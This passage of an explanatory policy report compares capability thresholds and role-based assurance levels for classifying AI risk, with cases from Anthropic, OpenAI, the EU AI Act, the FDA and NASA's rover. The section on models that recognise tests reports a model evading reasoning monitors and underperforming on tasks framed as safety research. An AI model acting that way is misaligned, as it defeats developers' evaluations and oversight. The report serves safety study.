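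Claude Code already lets administrators fix a default permission mode across an organisation and turn off the automatic mode. When Anthropic changed the standard default, customers who had pinned their own kept it. Administrators can also list actions that the automatic check must never approve, but a model still has to recognise those actions. A fixed permission is stronger because it doesn't depend on a model judging correctly.

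Fixed permissions can't limit how much people trust what they read. COMPAS could influence a judge without any permissions, and the printed warning did not keep its scores out of sentencing. Logs are more useful here. The airline could record which drafts engineers opened, how long they spent on each and how often they corrected them. If corrections fell from one draft in 20 to one in 200, either the drafter had improved or the engineers had stopped reading. Planting a few errors would show which, and the airline could then decide whether the drafter's level was still appropriate.

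Logs should also record what the component did, which permission allowed it and who approved it. Reviewers could then remove unused permissions, much as the Ariane board recommended switching off the alignment function.

An expiry date on a classification would force a review even when nothing seems to have changed. The right interval depends on how quickly the role can grow. An annual review may suit a program that does one fixed job, but it would be too slow for a coding agent whose longest stretches of unattended work nearly doubled in about three months. An organisation could also have the classification lapse after a certain number of sessions or when the number of copies doubles.

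Expiry is also risky if it switches off something people depend on. Ariane 5's inertial units shut down because of an error in a function that no longer mattered, and the board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data. An expired classification should reduce a component's authority before it stops the component. The drafter could go back to producing drafts that an engineer must check against the log, and the extra work would give the airline a reason to finish the review.

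## How do capability thresholds sort AI models?

A capability threshold applies to a model wherever someone uses it. If an airline let its AI note drafter also file the notes it writes, the drafter's role would grow, but the underlying model would normally stay in the same tier. The model moves up when its developer finds that it has a dangerous ability, or can no longer rule one out.

### From a severe harm to a safeguard

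Developers set and apply a threshold in five steps:

1. They name a severe harm.
2. They describe an ability that would let a person, or the model itself, cause that harm.
3. They test the model for the ability.
4. They add a safety margin, because tests can miss things and models keep improving.
5. If the model meets the threshold or comes within the margin, they apply safeguards they have already described.

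Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model meets the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. A model could know a great deal of biology and still not meet the threshold, because it depends on how much more people can do with the model than without it.

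Developers usually start with cheap tests, such as written questions about laboratory problems, and ask specialists to probe the model. A more direct test is a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly have to use the cheaper tests to guess how a trial would turn out.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined the safety margin by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A model had to be far enough below a threshold that a successor with six times as much effective compute would still be below it. The current policy gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last:

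ln(6) / ln(9) ≈ 0.82 years, or about ten months

If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last about five months. A developer that tested every six months could then miss a model crossing the threshold. The margin is also hard to measure. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). It had no technique for predicting the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

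A simpler margin is to apply the safeguards as soon as nobody can rule the ability out. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model met the weapons threshold.

The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers and pays outsiders to find ways around them. It also protects the model's weights against theft.

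A higher threshold covers novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred specialists. Anthropic then plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of use. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, which is more than it promises to do alone.

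### Three company frameworks

Twelve developers had published policies of this kind when the nonprofit evaluator METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies include Anthropic's, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Framework | What it tracks | What crossing a threshold requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Safeguards that the company plans for each threshold, and reports on the remaining risk |
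| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At the "High" level, safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Misuse, such as for weapons or cyberattacks; AI research and misalignment | Security for the model's weights, and a reviewed argument that releasing the model is acceptably safe |

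Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. The policy changed most in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

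This makes the tier much less binding than an assurance level in aviation. An aircraft maker must do level A work even if a competitor has skipped it, because the regulator would otherwise refuse to certify the aircraft.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on a system's role. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model with that capacity could therefore cross the threshold because staff gave it more access, even if its abilities hadn't changed.

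The current version of OpenAI's framework is older than the other two, but OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats an ability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring the danger to be measurable makes the scheme easier to apply, but could exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to test for.

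Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added a second kind, the tracked capability level, in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to some degree to the other two frameworks, since each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

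### Training compute as a stand-in

A law can't easily contain a test of biological skill, so legislators have used the amount of computation that goes into training. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens of training. Its developer can work this out before training begins.

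California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's own law uses a threshold of 10²⁵. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes this combination of technical and revenue thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a test that combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. It also adopts the $500 million revenue test and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed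 these amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, both laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Neither law requires particular safeguards once a model passes 10²⁶ operations. The states therefore use compute and revenue to decide which companies must have a framework, and the companies choose the capability thresholds in it.

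Compute is easy to count but only roughly predicts ability. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither law would cover the new model. A developer can also get a capable small model by training it on a larger one's answers. A model can do better on a hard problem if it uses more computation while answering, which doesn't count towards its training total. California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, which should help if legislators act on the reviews.

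### What the method does well

A developer can apply a capability threshold before anyone has assigned the model a role. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Engineers trying to classify Astra by role could have analysed only OpenAI's internal uses.

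Capability thresholds also cover deliberate misuse. If a chatbot correctly answers a question from someone planning an attack, no component has failed, so a search for failure conditions could easily miss the danger. Thresholds also address theft, because they attach protection to the model's weights. The monitors, permissions and human checks that justify a low level belong to the airline's system, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights.

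It also saves work, because one developer can assess a model once for thousands of customers, using specialists and internal versions of the model that an airline could never obtain. All these advantages depend on the developer placing the model in the correct tier.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured something close to what the weapons threshold describes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without AI models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet.

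The models did well on written biology tests, but they did not significantly change how many people completed the whole set of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, and a reason not to infer laboratory skill from written tests. It is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people finished. By a standard calculation, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 22%, so the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

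A precise result would not have settled the classification either, because Anthropic's threshold requires "significant" help and gives no number. One reviewer could reasonably decide that a factor of 1.4 is too small, while another could point to the top of the range and say that nobody has ruled the ability out. The trial also took place in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026.

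### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical. A company can cross it with models that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or with a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Progress meets the second condition if Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and if it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

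On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had published a document about its Claude Mythos 5.2 model the day before, in which it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned a trend rather than a single model.

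METR had just investigated the same question from inside the company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public measurement was a benchmark index that combines scores from many tests. The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 2:

| Evidence | Estimated speed-up |
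|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Benchmark trend since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The trend with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

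METR guessed, again with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion, and the people who saw all the evidence were also unsure of it.

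METR and Anthropic also disagreed about the date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings in November as showing that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

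Acting on an expectation gives a company a safety margin, because a benchmark trend shows that progress has doubled only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for the trend would apply its safeguards late. But an expectation is even harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models. Companies usually benefit from a lower tier, so it is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic put itself in a higher one. Another company with the same evidence could still expect less progress and put itself in a lower tier.

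### Why the measurements are getting worse

Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI may not show how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computation.

Cotra estimates that for AI to double overall progress without extra computation for training, it would currently have to increase research labour perhaps tenfold. Training methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast, and finding those improvements takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experimental computation doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic staff informally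 report a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to this estimate but only weakly supports it because both numbers are rough.

Surveys of staff can also be weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

A controlled trial would be better, but trials are becoming harder to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it. By February, so many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI that METR considered the results unreliable. The developers who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so leaving them out understates how much AI helps.

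By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research-related abilities were also getting harder to measure. In February, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet an earlier version of its research threshold, it had already written that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted.

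### Models that recognise a test

A developer also has to assume that a model performs in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

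This doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra hid any dangerous ability. But a model that can recognise a test could do worse on it, and the developer would then put the model in too low a tier. There is some evidence for this risk, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when the prompt presented them as safety research, and its output gave no sign of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

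Developers can make tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also train it on the tested task to see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it had been holding back. These checks can expose some hidden ability, but finding none doesn't prove that there is none.

### Ability can rise after the classification

A test measures what a model can do with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and people keep finding better ways to do it after the developer finishes testing.

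Repeated attempts are the simplest example. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. If a developer set the threshold at 50%, the model would be well below it with one attempt and above it with ten. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. Someone also has to recognise the successful answer, which is often easy in computer hacking because an attack either gets in or doesn't.

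Prompts that tell a model to reason step by step can have a similar effect, and so can tools that let it browse the web or run code. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its own tests had lacked repeated attempts or step-by-step prompting, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so a developer that tested only the version it sells could underestimate what a thief could do with the model.

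None of these changes has to alter the amount of computation used in original training, and better prompts and tools don't alter the weights either. But they can still make an old classification wrong, much as a new permission can make a component's role classification wrong. Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A better prompt or tool for an existing model would probably not trigger the extra analysis, so the model could wait up to six months for its next scheduled review.

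## What does each method miss, and can they be combined?

Capability thresholds classify a model, while role-based levels classify one use of it, so the same model can fall into very different tiers. Applying both methods to the same cases is a good way to find what each misses.

The cases below take the role-based tier from the US military's software criticality index, which runs from 1 (strictest) to 5, because it accounts for authority most explicitly. They take the capability tier from the thresholds in AI companies' frameworks.

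### Four cases on Earth

A small neural network that decides whether the object ahead of a car is a person and whether to brake is far below every capability threshold. Training a typical image classifier takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations, one ten-millionth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. But if the network misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them before the driver can react. That makes it autonomous software with a catastrophic failure, which is index 1. A more capable classifier would be less dangerous because it would miss fewer people.

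A model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon belongs in a high capability tier. If its developer publishes the weights, a role-based analysis has no specific system to assess, because anyone can download them and build any system around them. If an analyst instead assessed the use described on the developer's website, such as helping students with chemistry homework, the index would be 4.

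**A chatbot that does small harms to many users.** Suppose a chatbot is slightly too agreeable and leaves a few of its users more anxious or isolated. Its index is 4 because it only informs people's decisions and each harm is small, and it crosses no capability threshold. If it has 500 million users and harms one in 10,000 of them each month, that is 50,000 people a month, and neither method accounts for them. *Risk of What* argues that safety assessments should include psychological harm. This would add the harm to the list of hazards, but engineers would still need a way to add up thousands of small cases.

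An AI developer might use an unreleased model to write and run its AI research experiments. If the model speeds up research enough, it crosses a capability threshold. The company can also analyze the model's role, because it owns the whole environment, but the result depends on which consequences it includes. A failed experiment may waste a few hours of computing, which suggests index 4. A flaw that the model introduces into its successor's training code could matter much more, though the harm might appear a year later in a different system. If nobody else checked the code, that flaw could justify index 1.

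### A fifth case on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). People had planned rover drives for the previous 28 years. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Planners choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send them in advance.

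Claude used images from orbit and data on slopes to find hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then laid out a path between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. There were three checks between those commands and a stranded rover:

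1. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables.
2. They reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side, so the engineers divided the route more precisely there.
3. The rover's AutoNav system could steer around obstacles between waypoints, although it sees only from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead.

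The worst likely outcome is losing the rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again. Perseverance cost more than $2 billion, so its loss would pass the US military's $10 million threshold for a catastrophe. Claude's job would be at index 1 without checks and could be at index 2 with them, but only if the system has independent protection against each hazard, including sand. A capability threshold would put Claude in the same tier whether it was planning for the rover or drafting an email.

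| Case | Tier by capability | Tier by role |
|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier that brakes a car | Below every threshold | Index 1 |
| Claude planning a rover's drive | Same as any other use of that model | Index 2 with independent checks, otherwise 1 |
| Downloadable weights that could help a weapon maker | High | None, or misleadingly low |
| Chatbot with many small harms | Below every threshold | Index 4 |
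| Model doing research inside its developer | High, if it meets the research threshold | From 1 to 4, depending on the consequences included |

Taking the stricter of the two tiers is a simple way to combine the methods, but it can leave risks unaddressed because the tiers call for different work. Guarding a classifier's weights against theft doesn't make a pedestrian safer, and testing a chemistry tutor thoroughly doesn't stop someone who has downloaded it from using it to make a weapon. The chatbot would also still get a low tier.

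### The argument that safety belongs to systems

Critics of capability thresholds argue that a model by itself is the wrong thing to classify. Bloomfield and Rushby found that none of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned guards, diverse back-ups or layers of defence. They found that the frameworks mostly relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse."

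That criticism is now partly out of date because Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block misuse. However, these would not stop a well-meant but dangerous rover route.

Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise the interim scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul for leaving out "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. They expected people to start using frontier models for narrow jobs in place of custom software, and the rover planner is an example. They want developers to fully analyse the hazards of representative applications as well as worst cases, because the frameworks don't explain how the worst cases were chosen.

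In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument to misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a work deadline, and the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model isn't given. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

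"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences should be where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. It makes a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It also limits its main claim to misuse, and says the claim applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to capability thresholds than their essay's title suggests. They want testers to find out what attackers can do with the newest models, so that others have time to prepare. A threshold can provide that warning. But they reject treating a test result as proof that a model is safe to release.

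Khlaaf and West (2025) are more critical. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that nobody can assess safety "in general," and that broad capability tests are displacing hazard analysis even for military systems. They also object to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept. An AI company does both when it sets its own risk threshold and then judges its own model against it.

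This is a strong objection to who sets capability thresholds, but it can also apply to role-based levels if a company chooses them without a regulator. Khlaaf and West also treat many capability claims as speculative. That part of their argument has weakened since April 2025, now that OpenAI has said it can't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its Astra model.

Starr's work also helps with the chatbot. Under one set of values Starr described, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. Someone who prefers to add up the days would disagree, and no calculation can settle the disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly ask how to compare widespread distress caused by a language model with injuries at an AI-controlled chemical plant.

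A limit on each person's risk is not enough for a very popular product. Starr suggested that the risk from nuclear power should be no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. A chatbot with 500 million users could meet that limit while causing 50,000 deaths a year.

### When there is no system to analyse

The main reply is that a general-purpose model has no fixed system, so its developer can't begin a role-based analysis in the usual way.

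The car industry has a partial answer in ISO 26262, which lets a supplier develop a part for an assumed use and requires the carmaker to check that the assumptions hold in the actual car. An AI developer could similarly analyse a typical route planner and publish the conditions under which the analysis applies. This would save customers work and give them specific conditions to check.

Tiering by role would not help with stolen or openly published weights. Whoever obtains them chooses the prompt, the tools and any monitors, and an attacker has no reason to check whether the developer's assumptions still hold. A role-based analysis can cover misuse of a system that someone controls, but nobody controls every copy of a downloaded model.

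Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that society can still defend itself at the point of attack. They also want to compare an open model with what attackers can already get elsewhere. A group that included them used this approach in 2024 and found that open models added little to the risk from people discovering software flaws, but substantially increased the risk from fake intimate images. Someone would have to repeat the cyber assessment for a model like Astra.

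Downstream defences work best when an occasional failure is tolerable. An email scanner can miss a few messages without disaster, and its makers can learn from the misses. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, one miss might be too many, so it makes sense to control access to the model as well. Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the system level.

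Product rules usually apply when a company sells a product or puts it into service, but a research model could influence its successors for months before either happens. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that many policy proposals fail to confront the practical difficulties of creating powerful AI safely.

### The EU AI Act uses both methods

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by role and general-purpose models mainly by capability. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed most duties for high-risk systems.

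A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area that the Act lists, such as recruitment. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Those duties start on 2 August 2028.

Under the amended Act, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that a company uses only for convenience or better performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. So a company can't avoid the rule by calling a dangerous component a convenience feature.

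The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the difference with home heating. An AI system that adjusts a gas burner to save fuel has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would just make the house cold or the bill higher.

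The draft guidelines use the system's architecture and failure modes as the key evidence for judging the effects of failure, much as avionics engineers do. The burner example applies only "if the product is designed in a way that" makes the dangerous failure possible, so an independent gas cut-off might take the AI out of the high-risk class. In aviation, a good monitor might lower a component from level A to level C, which still requires a lot of work. Under the AI Act, a successful argument would remove all the high-risk duties, so companies have a strong reason to overstate how well the cut-off works.

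The guidelines also don't specify how likely failure must be, only that it must be more than "a theoretical possibility". According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines will not be binding, but authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark.

For some products, the class matters less than their industry's rules. Cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery are on a separate list, and most of the Act's requirements don't apply to them directly. Instead, regulators are supposed to build similar requirements into each industry's rules. The braking classifier could be high-risk under the Act, but vehicle law would determine what its maker had to do.

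### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system that works in a listed area can avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the four conditions, of which a system must meet at least one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
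- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives the example of a system that makes the information in CVs searchable for recruiters. The exemption would not apply if the system also profiled the applicants, for example by predicting how reliable each would be at work. A system that profiles people in a listed area is always high-risk.

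The company that supplies the system decides whether the exemption applies. It has to record its reasoning and register the system, but it doesn't need approval first. This is a weak point because two companies could describe the same product differently, and the less cautious one would have less work to do.

The draft guidelines interpret the exemptions narrowly to limit this. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system doesn't qualify for them if it is part of a larger system, including a group of AI agents, whose combined output materially influences a decision. Otherwise, a company could split a hiring agent into ten "narrow" tasks and claim an exemption for each. Aviation's limits on splitting a level A function prevent a similar workaround.

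Human review doesn't by itself lower a system's risk class. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose, and that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. A program that ranks applicants would therefore remain high-risk even if a recruiter made the final choice. This is sensible, because people often approve an AI agent's actions without noticing a dangerous one. Wilson Sonsini adds that human involvement can still be a sign that an exemption applies.

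### The presumption for large models

The AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk." A model belongs in it if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission can add smaller models on other grounds, including how many people use them. Developers of models in the class must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

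If the class is defined by comparison with the most advanced models, a model's status can change when other models improve. Suppose a model can help someone make a weapon, and competitors then release much better models. Apart from the compute presumption, the older model could fall out of the definition even though it remains just as useful to the weapon maker. A threshold that describes the dangerous ability would still cover it.

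The Act addresses the chatbot case better than either method alone. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's "reach," so the number of users can matter. However, the risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could argue that excessive agreeableness doesn't qualify because weaker chatbots have it too.

The Act is less clear about the research model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could argue that a model doing internal research stays outside the rules until its release. By then, it might have influenced the next model.

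The two parts of the Act are only loosely connected. A hiring system has the same class whether it uses a small classifier or a frontier model with access to the company's files, even though the frontier model may be harder to contain. Article 25 covers a change of purpose, but switching to a more capable model for the same job doesn't change the system's class.

### Influence and consequence at the FDA

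The US Food and Drug Administration uses a more gradual role-based rating for some AI models. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A model's risk rating depends on its influence (how much its output counts compared with other evidence) and on the consequence of a wrong decision.

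One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which trial patients are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital. The model alone determines where each patient goes, and a mistake could kill someone. The model is high-risk because its influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high.

In another example, a model uses images to check whether a factory has filled its vials with the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could also have serious consequences, but the factory separately measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model has less influence and gets a medium rating.

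This scheme could account for growing reliance on a model, which the AI Act might miss. If the factory stopped measuring samples, the model's influence would rise, and so would its risk, even though its task and code had not changed. The FDA would still depend on the company to report the change. The rating also requires judgement. A sample might catch a machine that was underfilling every vial, but it would probably miss one bad vial in 10,000. Sampling therefore reduces the model's influence over some errors more than others.

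For the rover, the consequence is high. Claude's influence is moderate because engineers can reject or change the route. If they began approving routes without looking at the ground-level photographs, Claude's influence would become high.

### Combining the methods on the rover

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a limit might specify how much a model may raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, but harder to apply. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends several kinds of measure, including the context in which people use a model, and adds that not every threshold needs to be about the model.

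Capability and role could have different jobs in one procedure. A model's capability would set a minimum for how well its developer must secure it, and would limit which claims about isolation other people should believe. Each use would then get its own level of assurance based on role. For the rover, the procedure might look like this:

| Step | Who does it | What it means for the rover | How it could fail |
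|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test and secure the model | Anthropic | Protect the weights and screen for misuse, whatever the customer is doing | Tests miss an ability, or the company interprets them too favourably |
| 2. State the limits on isolation | Anthropic | Report whether the model can break out of restricted software, recognise tests or give wrong answers without warning | The company withholds details, or a better prompt makes them out of date |
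| 3. Rate the worst outcome without checks | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) | Loss of the rover | The team overlooks something else the agent can reach |
| 4. Decide which checks deserve credit | JPL | Test the simulation, the human review and AutoNav separately | The checks share a blind spot |
| 5. Set the level and do the work | JPL | Require evidence suited to a mission-critical planner | A deadline leads the team to accept weaker evidence |
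| 6. Review the result and watch for changes | People outside the project | Repeat step 4 for a new model, and steps 3 to 5 for a new job | Nobody reports a gradual change |

The second and fourth steps connect the two methods. JPL's engineers used Claude through Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. At worst, a list of waypoints can send the rover somewhere bad. If the agent could also reach the system that transmits commands to Mars, an assessment of the worst outcome would have to cover anything those commands could do.

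Ordinary software restrictions would probably be enough to rule that out for a small image classifier, because the classifier can't look for a way around them. They would be much less convincing for a model that is very good at finding security flaws. JPL could run that model on a separate machine and let only a route file leave it. A simple program would then reject any file containing anything other than permitted driving commands. The rover's value would be the same with either model, but JPL would need more evidence before trusting the barrier around the more capable one.

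The file check would not catch a bad route, so JPL would also need to test the other three checks. Suppose one route in 100 would strand the rover, and the simulation, the engineers and AutoNav each catch 90% of these routes. If they fail independently, the chance of losing the rover on any drive is:

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000

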